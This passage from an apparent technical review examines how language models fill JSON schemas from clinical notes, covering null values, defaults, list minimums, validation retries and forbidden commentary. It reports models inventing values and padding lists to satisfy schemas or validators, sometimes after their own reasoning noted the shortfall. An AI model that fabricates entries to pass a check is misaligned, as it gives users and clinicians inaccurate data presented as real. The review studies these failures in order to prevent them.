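An alternative to changing the schema is to tell the model not to guess. Usman added a system instruction telling the model not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. Fabrication fell from 39% to 4% in prose responses on an earlier version of the task.

The instruction had much less effect in JSON without an escape value. Four of the six models in this test (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma models) had a fabrication rate of 100% with and without the instruction. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to zero. Opus's rate was already low without the instruction, so it had little room to fall.

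Usman ran ten trials per model with the instruction. By the interval method the paper uses elsewhere, ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The test is large enough to show that the instruction did not eliminate fabrication in those four models, but too small to show that it had no effect. The instruction to state that the data were missing also conflicted with the schema, which had no field designed for such a statement.

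When told not to guess, Phi-4 returned null in every field, even though the schema did not allow it. Constrained decoding would have blocked those nulls. When the schema allowed an escape value but the prompt lacked the instruction, Phi-4 fabricated in 98% of trials. For this model, then, the instruction mattered more than permission to return null. Usman reports no test that combines the two.

Strict clinical prompts both permit null and tell the model to use it when information is missing, as in rule 3 and the field descriptions of Spaanderman and colleagues. PhantomFill found that small models rarely use an escape value, which shows that adding null to the permitted values may not be enough on its own. It did not test an instruction like rule 3, so its finding does not show that small models would fail to follow one.

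The percentages are hard to apply to a hospital for several other reasons. PhantomFill is one researcher's work and uses synthetic inputs in English. Usman expects medical records to give the same results but says the study has not shown this. People often guess at the mood of a crowd, so a model trained on their writing may be more likely to invent a mood than a tumour grade. The test inputs also had no information for any of the fields in question, whereas a real pathology report has it for most of them and lacks it for a few. When a model has real values for the other fields, it might be more likely to use the default for the missing ones, or it might continue the pattern and invent values for the remaining fields too.

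### What the vendors document

Whether a model can leave a field empty also depends on the vendor's software. With OpenAI's structured-output feature, developers must mark every field as required. To let the model leave a field empty, they give it two permitted types, such as text and null. The output then always contains the field, but its value can be null.

The example in OpenAI's documentation is risky to copy into a clinical schema. Its temperature unit field may be text or null, but the field's closed list contains only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value has to satisfy both rules, so a standard validator would reject null. A safe version of the vascular invasion field would include null in both the closed list and the types, or use a text value such as "Not specified". In *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer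 forum, a user who found that GPT-4o mini sometimes omitted the field asks whether the example guarantees "F", "C" or null.

OpenAI also warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed phrase in such cases. This would help if someone sent a dental letter to the liver registry, but it doesn't address the more common case of a liver report that contains values for only six of the seven fields.

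According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, fields are optional unless the developer marks them as required, which forces the model to provide a value. If the prompt does not contain enough context, the model answers "mainly based on the data it was trained on". If a tumour grade is missing, the model could therefore give whichever grade is most common in medical writing.

Google Cloud recommends letting fields accept null and says this helps reduce hallucinations, though it gives no figures. In its example, a weekly weather forecast, the wind speed field is required but accepts null, and the humidity field is optional. The printed output has a wind speed of null where the forecast doesn't mention wind, and no humidity field where it doesn't mention humidity. A program that reads such output has to recognise both as missing information, or it may count one as a missing value and the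 other as an error.

Anthropic also permits optional fields, but according to its guide to structured outputs, a request may contain at most 24 of them, and at most 16 fields with more than one permitted type. The software compiles the schema into a grammar before the model starts writing, and every optional field roughly doubles part of that grammar. Murin's schema has 17 fields, which would exceed the second limit by one if each accepted null as a second type. It would avoid the problem because its "not_documented" is an ordinary text value on a closed list. A numeric field such as tumour size is harder to handle, since accepting null requires a second type.

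When a schema becomes too complex, Anthropic suggests making a field required and having the model write a default, provided the field has a reasonable one. This is essentially rule 3, recommended here to keep the grammar small. Some developers may make fields required unintentionally. According to the guide's language-specific instructions, Anthropic's Java library marks every field it derives from a Java class as required, even if the developer has declared it optional. If a developer declared the chemotherapy field optional so that the model could skip it, the model would still have to fill it in.

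Missing information causes a similar problem with tools, which are functions that a model can call during a conversation. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that Opus is much more likely than Sonnet to notice a missing required value and ask for it, while Sonnet may infer one. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, the model might fill in New York. This difference agrees with how the two models handled the social media posts. Anthropic's *Define tools* adds that Haiku models may infer missing values, which is the opposite of what Haiku did in its 40 refusals. In a conversation, the user can answer the model's question or correct its guess, but usually nobody is available to do so when a program processes thousands of old pathology reports overnight.

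Both OpenAI and Anthropic let a model refuse a request despite the schema, but they describe this as a safety measure, so a developer can't count on it when a report is simply missing information. In its guide to the Gemini API, Google tells developers to check the values in their own software and handle outputs that fit the schema but are wrong.

A developer can also build a refusal into the schema. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes sending empty input to GPT-5.2 with an instruction to leave all fields at their default values. The model returned an invoice with invented details. The user could not reproduce the fault outside OpenAI's test page, so this example is weak evidence about the model. But a reply proposes a useful design, in which the schema accepts either the full set of fields or a short object that reports insufficient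 information. The model can then reject a blank page or the wrong kind of document without breaking the schema. If a report lacks only the tumour grade, that field still needs an escape value.

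## Choosing the default value: blank, null, "no" or "not documented"

A developer who gives the tumour grade an escape value still has to choose what that value will be. Years later, an analyst without access to the prompt might look up vascular invasion in the liver registry for patients whose pathologists never mentioned it. The analyst might find an empty cell, a 0, a "no" or "not documented", and would draw a different conclusion from each.

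| Default | What a later reader will probably take it to mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| missing key | nobody asked for this field | the model may have looked and found nothing |
| null | the value is unknown | some database queries skip nulls without warning |
| empty string | blank, for whatever reason | software may count it as an entry |
| 0 | a count or measurement of zero, or "absent" | it looks the same as a real zero |
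| "no" | a doctor ruled the finding out | the doctor may never have considered it |
| "not documented" | the note doesn't mention it | the model may have overlooked it |

dottxt, a company that makes structured-output software, recommends in its documentation that developers keep a missing key separate from a null. A missing key should mean "we didn't ask", and null should mean "we asked, but the answer is unknown". If the registry adds a hepatitis B field next year, for instance, this year's records will lack the key, and a reader can tell that nobody searched those notes for it. But the company's own example blurs the line. In a database of contacts, the nickname field is optional, and the key is missing when the model didn't extract a nickname, even though the schema did ask for one. Rule 2 of the strict prompt avoids the problem by requiring every field in every output. The difference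 may not last anyway, because a program that turns JSON into a table will often leave an empty cell in both cases.

Null and the empty string look alike on a screen but behave differently in a database. In SQL, the standard query language, a count of the entries in a column normally leaves out nulls but includes empty strings, so a registry that stores missing tumour grades as empty strings could appear to have a grade for every patient. But a search for patients whose vascular invasion is not "yes" will skip those with a null, while returning those marked "no" or "not documented".

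The better default also depends on the field's type: null for numbers, and a named value such as "not documented" for closed lists. In their liver tumour prompt, Spaanderman and colleagues make the empty string the default for the number of tissue samples, a numeric field. A numeric column can't store text, so whoever loads the data has to convert the blank into something else and could easily choose 0 by mistake.

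Zero is safe only if the prompt reserves it for real zeros. Murin does this for the number of medicines a patient started in hospital. The model returns 0 if the note has a clear medication list and nothing on it is new, and null if there is no clear list. Spaanderman and colleagues also separate 0 from "missing" when counting infarcts (areas of dead tissue) on brain scans. However, they tell the model to return 1 if the radiologist confirms infarcts without giving a number, so a 1 in their data can mean "one" or "at least one".

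A default of "no" is the hardest to defend. If the prompt prescribes "no" for notes that don't mention a condition, a model that returns it has followed its instructions, and a test of compliance will find no error. But the database then contains a negative finding that no doctor made, which the schema's designer has in effect fabricated in advance.

### Denied and not mentioned

Clinical language processing had this problem long before large language models. Doctors mention many findings to rule them out, so a program that searches for "pneumonia" also picks up "no evidence of pneumonia". Researchers call the distinction assertion status. Murin traces it to a 2009 algorithm called ConText, which detects negation in clinical reports, and to a 2010 research challenge on concepts and assertions in clinical text.

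A program that labels the findings in a note can ignore whatever the doctor left out, because there is no phrase to label. But when a model fills in a template, the developer has chosen the fields before the model sees the note, so even a finding the note doesn't mention needs a value. If the field allows only two values, such as "yes" and "no", an unmentioned finding gets the same value as one the doctor confirmed or ruled out.

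In one worked answer by Spaanderman and colleagues, a field records whether the surgeon performed a hemihepatectomy, the removal of the left or right half of the liver. Its only options are "Yes" and "Not specified", and the prompt writes "Not specified" as an empty string. The surgeon in the example removed a small wedge. The sample reasoning reads "only a wedge, not a hemihepatectomy", and the answer given is an empty string. The example teaches the model to recognise a clear denial but store it as a blank, as it would if the pathologist had written nothing about the extent of the surgery.

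Offering only "Yes" and blank loses little for hemihepatectomy, since a pathologist who receives half a liver is unlikely to leave that out. It does more harm for fibrosis (scarring) in the liver tumour prompt. A study of tumours in healthy livers would need the reports that rule out fibrosis, but in the extracted data they look the same as reports that don't mention it. The best configurations scored 0.97 for hemihepatectomy and 0.96 for fibrosis, but these scores can't reflect this loss because the human annotators had the same two options.

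For brain scans, Spaanderman and colleagues usually code an explicitly absent finding as 0 and an unmentioned one as "missing". The exception is superficial siderosis, a deposit of iron that bleeding leaves on the surface of the brain. They instruct the model to return 1 if siderosis "is mentioned" and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this would code "no siderosis" as 1. Their worked example sensibly codes that phrase as 0, but 0 is also the default for a report that never mentions siderosis.

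A more recent design appears in *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for a study of about 7,000 prostate scans at a London hospital. A language model will read clinic letters to check whether each patient has conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. For diabetes, the schema allows true, false and null, with the rule "false only where explicitly denied; null where not mentioned". In the protocol's invented example letter, cardiovascular disease is false because the letter says "no history of cardiovascular disease", and kidney disease is null because the letter doesn't mention it.

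The model must also return a quotation with every true or false, and software then searches the letter for it. If the quotation isn't there, the software replaces the value with null and flags the case. This check should be particularly useful for "no", because if the letter doesn't mention the item, there is no denial for the model to quote. The check can still miss errors, since the search confirms only that the words appear in the letter, not that they support the answer.

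Huang and colleagues also plan to keep missing information separate from negative findings in their prediction model. The model multiplies each variable's contribution by 1 if the variable is present and by 0 if it is missing, so a patient with no information about diabetes does not count as a patient without diabetes. But null will cover conditions that the letter doesn't mention, values that failed the quotation check, and every field for a patient whose extraction failed altogether. A second field giving the reason would distinguish these cases. The design is careful, but the protocol has no results yet to show whether it works.

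### Falling back on the first permitted value

Some prompts set a default for each type of field. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tests how well models extract JSON from images such as menus, charts and app screens. If the model can't read a required field, its prompt tells it to use the schema's own default. If there isn't one, the model should enter the first permitted value of a closed list, "#" for text, 0 for a number, false for a yes-or-no field and 1 January 1970 for a date. It may return null only if the schema allows it. The prompt calls these values placeholders and also tells the model to "never hallucinate values".

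"#" is easy to recognize as a placeholder, but the first value on a closed list looks like a real answer. If the registry's list for vascular invasion is "Yes", "No", "Not specified" and the schema declares no default, every report that doesn't mention vascular invasion gets "Yes" under the rule, even though "Not specified" is on the list. If "No" came first, those reports would all get "No" instead.

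The rule would be even more dangerous for a diagnosis. Murin's schema lists 47 reasons for hospital admission, starting with acute heart failure. Under the SO-Bench rule, the model would record acute heart failure for a patient whose note gave no readable reason, and a researcher might conclude that the condition was especially common among patients with poor records. Similarly, if a number is missing and 0 is below the permitted minimum, the model should enter the lowest valid number, so it would record a 1 mm tumour in a size field with a minimum of 1.

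The rule makes sense for a benchmark. Feng and colleagues also applied it when preparing the reference answers, so an unreadable field has one predictable answer that a program can score. However, this means a placeholder diagnosis would count as correct. They did not test the rule on clinical notes. A developer reusing such a prompt can make it much safer by declaring "not documented" as the default in the schema, since the rules give a declared default priority over the first item on the list.

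### What a default of "no" does to a smoking rate

Suppose a hospital uses a model to extract smoking status from 1,000 notes. The doctor recorded that the patient smokes in 100 notes, that the patient does not smoke in 300, and nothing about smoking in 600. Assume the doctors were right and the model follows its instructions perfectly.

With a default of "no", the database contains 100 smokers and 900 non-smokers, a prevalence of 10%. If the same model reads the same notes with a default of "not documented", the database contains 100 smokers, 300 non-smokers and 600 unknowns. An analyst who leaves out the unknowns then gets a prevalence of 100 / 400, or 25%.

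Neither figure need be the true rate, which depends on the 600 patients whose notes are silent. If *r* is the share of them who smoke, then

$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{100 + 600r}{1000}$$

The 10% figure is right only if none of the 600 patients without a documented smoking status smoke, and the 25% figure only if they smoke at the same rate as the documented patients. Doctors may ask about smoking mainly when a patient has a cough or heart disease, in which case the undocumented patients probably smoke less. If 10% of them smoke, the true rate is 16%. But doctors may also skip the question when a patient is too ill to answer, and those patients could well smoke more. The notes alone are compatible with any rate from 10% to 70%.

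A separate value shows the analyst that 60% of the patients have no recorded status, although it can't establish which rate is true. The analyst can then calculate the whole range of possible rates or look for the missing information elsewhere. If the default is "no", the analyst can't distinguish the 600 notes that don't mention the status from the 300 denials unless someone rereads the notes.

The "no" default can also create a false trend. If the hospital adds a smoking question to its admission form, the next 1,000 notes might give the smoking status of 800 patients, of whom 25% smoke. The extracted smoking rate would then rise from 10% to 20%, even though the rate among documented patients stayed at 25%.

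### How consistently models separate "no" from silence

A third value is useful only if the model applies it consistently, and Murin's study suggests that models have trouble doing so. Murin tested the extraction of 17 fields, such as kidney injury, living alone and referral to cardiac rehabilitation, from discharge summaries at a US medical centre. Murin wrote three prompts for the same schema: prose instructions, a version that told the model to find the evidence for each field first, and a questionnaire. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, ran all three prompts with random sampling turned off.

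On 6,500 notes, the smaller model's answers differed between prompts 24,523 times:

| Conflicting answers | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| "no" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

Murin then merged "no" and "not documented" into a single value, without running the model again, which left 7,688 disagreements. The 68.6% drop matches the first row of the table because merging two values always removes the conflicts between them. That share is notable for its size, since merging would have removed only a third of the disagreements if they had been spread evenly over the three pairs. Some imbalance is to be expected, though, because "not documented" was by far the most common answer for most fields. Murin also describes disagreements involving "yes" as a small minority, which understates them, because they make up 31% of the original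 total.

The study's main measure is Cohen's kappa, which is useful when one answer dominates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of notes on which two prompts give the same answer, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each prompt gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two prompts each answer "yes" on 10 of 100 notes and "not documented" on the rest, and they agree on 88 notes. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of notes, so kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

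Murin calculated kappa for each field and each pair of prompts on 1,500 notes that both models had processed, leaving out one field with too few "yes" answers. The medians were:

| Model | Three values | "No" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The larger model was clearly more consistent with merged values but had no advantage with three values. Using a larger model therefore doesn't seem to have made the distinction between findings the record denies and findings it doesn't mention any more consistent.

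Changing the model had a greater effect than changing the prompt. When both models received the same prompt, the median kappa between their answers ranged across prompts from only 0.32 to 0.43 with three values, and from 0.68 to 0.70 with two. If a registry replaces its model halfway through a project, the number of recorded denials could therefore rise or fall for no clinical reason.

Murin's account of individual fields is less reliable. For kidney injury, the larger model's kappa was 39.7 points below the smaller model's with three values and 6.1 points above it after merging. The larger model's kappa must therefore have risen about 46 points more than the smaller one's, but Murin says the opposite, that merging raised the smaller model's kappa sharply and the larger model's only modestly. The pooled counts don't depend on this explanation, so they are safer to use.

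It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models. All three prompts state that a missing mention does not by itself mean "no", but their rules for when to answer "no" differ. If a patient was temporarily delirious and the note doesn't mention dementia, the prose prompt calls for "no" under long-term cognitive impairment. The evidence-first prompt accepts either "no" or "not documented". The questionnaire also calls for "no" here, but elsewhere reserves "no" for explicit negative statements. Murin hypothesizes that the schema requires a distinction the model can't make consistently. Conflicting instructions could explain part of the same pattern.

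If so, better instructions should help, and some evidence suggests they did. An early version of the questionnaire repeatedly produced different answers from the other two prompts, such as "no" where they produced "not documented". Murin had GPT-5.4 rewrite it, and the disagreements that the rewrite targeted fell from 547 to 75 on the 150 notes used for tuning. The final questionnaire instructs the model not to answer "no" merely because the patient's stay looks uncomplicated.

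None of these figures measures accuracy, because nobody labelled the notes by hand. Two prompts could produce the same wrong answer, and the prompt whose answer differs from the others could be correct.

### Three values or two

The instability affects the smoking example because the 25% depends on the number of denials. If a reworded prompt moved 100 of the 300 denials to "not documented", the rate among documented patients would rise to 100 / 300, or 33%. If it moved 100 silent notes to "no", the rate would fall to 100 / 500, or 20%. The 10% would stay the same in both cases, but only because it counts every patient with unknown smoking status as a non-smoker.

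For most registries, it is better to extract three values ("yes", "no" and "not documented") and merge them later if the analysis allows it. Merging takes one line of code, as in Murin's analysis, while splitting a merged value means going back to the notes. The difference between "no" and "not documented" matters to a researcher who needs a denominator or wants to know whether doctors are asking the question at all, but a hospital that only wants a list of patients with a documented fall risk can ignore it.

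For some fields, such as hemihepatectomy in a pathology report, the lack of a mention does suggest absence. Even then, the analyst can make that assumption after extraction, where others can see and test it, instead of building it into the default.

If the "no" values matter, a three-way list isn't enough to support them. The developer can define in the prompt what counts as a denial, with examples from borderline notes, or require a quotation, as Huang and colleagues do. Murin suggests recording in a separate field whether the note addresses the topic. For smoking, one field would record whether the note mentions it and another whether the patient smokes, with null for notes that don't mention it. Murin didn't test this, or a prompt that asks for only two values from the start, so it is unclear whether either would be more consistent than merging the values afterwards.

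## Lists: minimum counts, padding and automatic retries

A field such as vascular invasion holds one value, so a developer can specify every permitted answer in advance, including "not documented". For a list of medications, lesions or symptoms, the correct number of entries depends on the note. The liver report names one segment, but a discharge summary may name eighteen drugs or none. The natural default is therefore an empty list, which is as ambiguous as a blank because the patient may take no medicines or the doctor may not have recorded them.

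A list can also be partly right. In one example from *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of extractions from discharge summaries, the eighteenth drug on a patient's admission list was sliding-scale insulin, but the extracted list has no insulin. This kind of omission is harder to notice than one in a single field, because a list of seventeen drugs looks complete, while a missed field leaves a default value that someone can query.

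Such omissions seem to be common. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), models listed the current medications of 200 patients, and average precision was at least as high as average recall in all 20 combinations of model and input format. Smaller models plateaued at about 7 to 10 drugs, while Llama-3.3-70B stayed nearly perfect on longer lists. The input was structured health records, so models reading free text might do worse.

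A developer who notices missing drugs may want to require a minimum number of entries, using the JSON Schema keyword "minItems". Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% of 9,542 real-world schemas required at least one entry in a list of strings or objects, and only 0.3% required two or more. Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock supports only minimums of 0 and 1, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. Anthropic offers a function that moves constraints its software can't enforce into the field descriptions, where the model can read them.

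### What a minimum does to a list

Barali and Paudel tested eight open-weight models, with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, on 558 short passages from emails, meetings, receipts, job advertisements, clinical case reports, product reviews, Wikipedia and novels. Each passage contained zero to six true items, such as the requests in an email. They registered their analysis plan before the full run. To check their answer lists, both researchers counted the items in 40 passages without looking at the lists. One researcher's count matched the list on 35 passages and the other's on 38.

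Most versions of the prompt included a schema and an instruction to list all the items. Some of these schemas set a minimum of 1, 3 or 5 entries, which the decoder either did or did not enforce. If a document contains *n* true items and the schema requires a larger number, *k*, a truthful list is *k* − *n* entries short.

One email made a single request, asking how much time the recipient expected to spend on certain matters. When it had to return at least three items, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence saying that the accounting group knew the answer would be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan". The last two entries are padding, which means entries that are not true items and only help the list reach a stated number.

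The table pools results from all eight models and from requests for three or five entries. A list is over-long if its entries, not counting repeats and placeholders such as "none found", outnumber the true items in the document. The first column of figures covers documents with fewer true items than requested, and the second covers all documents with at least one.

| Version of the request | Over-long lists (%) | True items missed (%) |
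|---|---|---|
| no number | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| minimum shown in the schema | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1 | 8.6 |
| minimum shown, plus "fewer is fine" | 31.0 | 24.3 |
| minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 13.6 |
| maximum shown in the schema | 35.7 | 20.9 |
| "up to" the number, in prose | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| "exactly" the number, in prose | 50.9 | 21.6 |

The 34.5% in the first row is ordinary extraction error, since those prompts gave the models no number to reach. To separate this error from padding, Barali and Paudel looked at cases in which a model's list was the right length when the request gave no number. Showing a minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, compared with only 5.0% for a maximum. A minimum did not lengthen lists when the document already had enough items, so the models were evidently adding items to reach the minimum.

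Even Gemma 4 31B, which produced the fewest over-long lists when the request gave no number, went from 14.4% to 62.5% when a minimum was shown. GPT-5.5 changed similarly when Usman removed the escape value from its schema. The rate for Qwen3.5-0.8B fell from 30.9% to 24.9%, but only because two thirds of its outputs were unreadable when a minimum was shown, and the study counts those as empty lists. Excluding this model, the pooled rate rises from 35.0% without a minimum to 59.8% with one.

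The 90.1% for an enforced minimum is less surprising, because the mask makes a shorter list almost impossible and only placeholders or repeats can fill the spare places harmlessly. Enforcement also roughly halved the share of missed items, from 17.0% to 8.6%. Models that have to write more entries include more of the true ones. A developer who shows the model the minimum without enforcing it gets the padding but not the reduction in missed items.

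### Documents with nothing to list

The most common minimum in public schemas is one, which a developer would set to stop medication lists from coming back empty. Barali and Paudel tested it on 105 documents that contained no true items. With no minimum in the schema, 34.9% of outputs listed an invented item. Showing the model a minimum of one raised this to 42.3%, and enforcing the minimum raised it to 82.4%. Nearly all the remaining enforced outputs must have contained a placeholder, since enforcement ruled out an empty list.

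Suppose a clinic has 200 letters that mention no medication. At these rates, about 70 of those patients would get a false medication entry if the schema set no minimum, and about 165 would if the decoder enforced a minimum of one. The rates come mostly from non-clinical text, so these counts are only an illustration, but removing the minimum seems to solve only part of the problem. Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum lowered the rate of false entries to 30.0%, and adding a line saying that fewer items are fine lowered it to 31.8% with a shown minimum. Both rates are slightly lower than the rate with no minimum.

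### Medications in case reports

Seventy of the 558 documents were passages of three to eight sentences from published clinical case reports. The models had to list the drugs, by name or by class, that the patient had taken or received. These documents give the most direct evidence on padding in medical text, and the effect was smaller than average:

| Effect of showing a minimum | Case reports | All documents |
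|---|---|---|
| Extra entries per list | +0.28 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.37) | +0.62 (0.46 to 0.78) |
| Over-long lists, in percentage points | +15.2 (11.4 to 19.1) | +20.9 (19.5 to 22.3) |

Even in the case reports, requiring a minimum number of entries made about one additional list in seven too long. Raising the minimum from three to five added another 0.16 entries, though the interval just includes zero. These figures are changes, so the overall rate of 55.4% should not be applied to medication lists.

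Barali and Paudel print one example from this set, chosen by a fixed rule. The passage mentioned an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and a β-blocker. When shown a minimum of five, Ministral 3 14B listed all three drugs, then added a contrast agent for coronary angiography and sedation for a heart biopsy, each followed by "(if applicable)". Patients often receive these during such procedures, so both entries look like unsupported inferences. A reader would see the caveat in brackets, but a program that matches entries to a drug dictionary might discard it.

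### Why padding is hard to catch

Most padding is real text from the document. Under a shown minimum, 62.9% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as "SUB TOTAL" in a list of items bought. Another 7.5% were fragments of a true item that the model had split in two. The study's matching software classed 29.5% as invented, or 23.4% after a correction based on entries the researchers labelled by hand. Under an enforced minimum, the share of real text of the wrong kind rose to 79.6%.

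A developer might try to remove padding by checking that each entry occurs in the source. Barali and Paudel ran this check after the main study, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation style. Only 0.6% of the invented entries passed, but 46.6% of all extra entries passed under a shown minimum, and 65.6% under an enforced one. The check would also remove correct entries, since only 80.6% of those that matched true items passed. Some of the correct entries that failed were summaries of meetings, which models had to put in their own words. An entry that corrects the spelling of a drug would also fail.

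Clinical notes often contain medically plausible text that a model could use as padding. If a schema required at least two tumours from the liver report, a model could add "moderate steatosis", which is a real finding in the report but not a tumour. A model could also pad a medication list with penicillin from a letter that says "allergic to penicillin". Searching the letter for "penicillin" would appear to confirm the entry, and only someone who read the sentence would see the mistake.

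### What the remedies cost

The simplest fix is to leave out the minimum. A developer who can't change the schema could add the line that Barali and Paudel tested: "If the document contains fewer than *k*, list all available ones." With this line, lists were on average 0.77 entries shorter than when the request gave no number. Over-long lists fell from 55.4% to 31.0%, but the share of missed items rose to 24.3%. Compared with having no minimum, the share of over-long lists was 3.5 percentage points lower and the share of missed items was 7.3 points higher, so leaving out the minimum is better for a hospital that needs complete medication lists.

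The line's effect on missed items varied greatly between models. With it, Gemma 4 31B missed 7.9% of true items, slightly fewer than the 8.6% it missed without any number, and its rate of over-long lists returned almost to normal. Olmo 3.1 32B missed 34.6%, three times its usual share. Qwen3.5-27B still produced longer lists with the line than it did with no number. The pooled figures show a trade-off between fabrication and omission, but a team using Gemma might hardly notice it.

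Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced the share of over-long lists under an enforced minimum from 90.1% to 51.0%. In the case reports, it removed 0.57 surplus entries for every place the document couldn't fill, close to the overall figure of 0.54. The two smallest models barely used the option and still produced over-long lists in 89.6% and 83.0% of cases. Ministral 3 14B used it too much, apparently writing "N/A" where it could have listed a true item. Its over-long lists fell from 97.2% to 24.3%, but its missed items rose from 9.9% to 29.4%. The receiving software also has to delete these entries, or it will count a patient with one drug and two "N/A"s as taking three.

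Setting a maximum causes little padding, but models include fewer true items. Asking for "up to" a number of items gave the best overall balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.60 against 0.53 for no number, mainly because it shortened very long lists. It still made over-long lists more frequent, because some models added items to reach the limit. If a patient takes twelve drugs, any limit below twelve guarantees omissions. When documents held more items than the limit, models missed later items more often than the first one, so drugs at the end of a long medication list would be particularly likely to be missed.

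Letting the models reason before answering did not reduce padding either. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum, reasoning raised its rate of over-long lists from 43–47% to 81–83%. Gemma's rate rose from 61.8% to 66.1%, although the average length of its lists hardly changed. A phrase search found that Qwen's reasoning mentioned the shortage of items in 88–89% of its over-long outputs. Qwen therefore usually padded the list after its reasoning had identified the shortage.

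### Automatic retries

Many programs prompt the model again when its output fails validation. Instructor, a Python library for structured output, adds the validation error to the prompt as feedback and requests a new answer, according to its *Retry Mechanisms* guide. Whether this is safe depends on what the model must change to pass validation.

Retries work well for notation errors, because the model already has the right content and only has to rewrite it in the required form. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, gave three open-weight models 320 written clinical scenarios and asked for diagnoses, billing codes and prescriptions in a fixed structure. At first, 89.0% of the outputs met the schema, and after at most two retries 99.0% did. Typical errors were "BD" where the schema required "BID" (both mean twice a day) and "CPT_74140" where it required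 "74140".

Verma observed much the same with Claude Haiku 4.5 on non-clinical text. All 475 of its first attempts failed because of code fences, and retries produced valid output in 451 cases. In the other 24, the text was still too long after the last retry. Neither study checked whether the content was correct.

Shen's schema requires flags stating that someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions, and the validator accepts only true for them. If a model returned false because the scenario mentioned no such check, the validator would reject the output and the model would be prompted again for a permitted value. A record changed to true would then count as a successful repair.

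A minimum count has the same flaw. When a document has fewer items than the minimum, a list that contains only true items always fails validation, so the retry pushes the model to add items to a list that should stay short. Barali and Paudel sent back each list that fell below a shown minimum once, with the validation error. For documents with fewer items than the minimum, the table gives the share of these lists that were over-long, meaning they had more items than the document did. Some were over-long even before the retry. For example, a list of two items from a document with one is already over-long, but it still falls below a minimum of three.

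| Model | Before the retry (%) | After the retry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0 | 78.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5 | 81.6 |

Gemma did best partly because it marked the shortage in 30% of its new answers, for instance with a placeholder. Barali and Paudel did not test a retry message that also allowed fewer items. Until someone does, it seems sensible to retry automatically only when the error concerns notation, such as a code fence or the wrong abbreviation. If the error concerns missing information, the program should accept the short list or send the note to a person.

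### Which instruction should win

Whether the extra entries are a failure is a matter of judgement. The prompt said to list all the items, the schema required at least three, and the document had one. A model that pads the list obeys the schema, so a developer who wrote "at least three" might not call the padding a failure. Barali and Paudel reply that the instruction concerns the specific document, whereas a developer writes the schema once for every document, and that a short list is still correct data. This is persuasive for a patient record, because a drug that the patient doesn't take is a false entry whichever instruction produced it. The measured change in list length is the same whether or not padding counts as a failure.

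A more practical limitation is that the study tested no closed models, which may pad less. GPT-5.5 seldom invented entries for Usman's minimum-count arrays, but those tickets contained no customer's words it could have copied. Barali and Paudel ran six larger open-weight models on hosted services, and all six lengthened their lists when shown a minimum, so size alone does not seem to prevent padding.

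The study also deliberately included many documents with too few items, and it doesn't estimate how often such documents occur in practice. Each entry was a single string, such as a drug name, whereas a hospital's medication list usually needs a dose, a route and a frequency for each drug. A padded entry would then need values for those fields too. If the model had copied "penicillin" from the allergy section, the letter would contain no dose for it, but a schema with required fields and no escape value would still require one.

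## Forbidding commentary: what is lost with the explanation

When Ministral 3 14B padded a medication list with a contrast agent and a sedative, it marked both entries "(if applicable)". Rule 4 of the strict prompt forbids such remarks and all other explanations. The ban is meant to stop text such as "Here is the extracted data", which can break a parser. But it can also remove caveats that warn a reader that a value is a guess, and reasoning that may help the model find the right value.

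Without forbidding commentary, a developer can prevent chatter with a working decoder mask, or usually extract the JSON object from the surrounding text with a few lines of code. The caveats and reasoning lost when commentary is forbidden are harder to replace.

### When the caveat disappears

One faulty output in Neveditsin and colleagues' paper lists a patient's symptoms with remarks in brackets. It includes shortness of breath, "not explicitly stated but implied by SpO2: 100%". SpO2 is blood oxygen saturation, and 100% is normal, so it does not imply breathlessness. Another entry is "abdominal distension (nondistended)", where the remark, meaning not swollen, contradicts the symptom.

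A doctor who saw the remarks would probably reject both entries. Without the remarks, a database would list shortness of breath and abdominal distension as ordinary findings, although the model guessed one and the note apparently ruled out the other.

In this case, neither entry could have reached a database, because this was one of the study's endlessly repeating outputs. The study did not score content, so it cannot show how often models add such remarks. If remarks had been banned, the model might have dropped the guess too. It might also have kept the guess and dropped only the warning, since Rule 4 forbids explaining a guess but not making one.

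### How reasoning can help one field and harm another

If a model first writes that the cut surface in the liver report is the surgical margin, it is more likely to enter 4 in the margin field. Under rule 4, the model has to write the value directly after the field name, though many recent models can still reason in a hidden passage before the visible answer.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, write the effect of reasoning as a sum:

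$$P(Y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x) \cdot P(Y \mid x, r)$$

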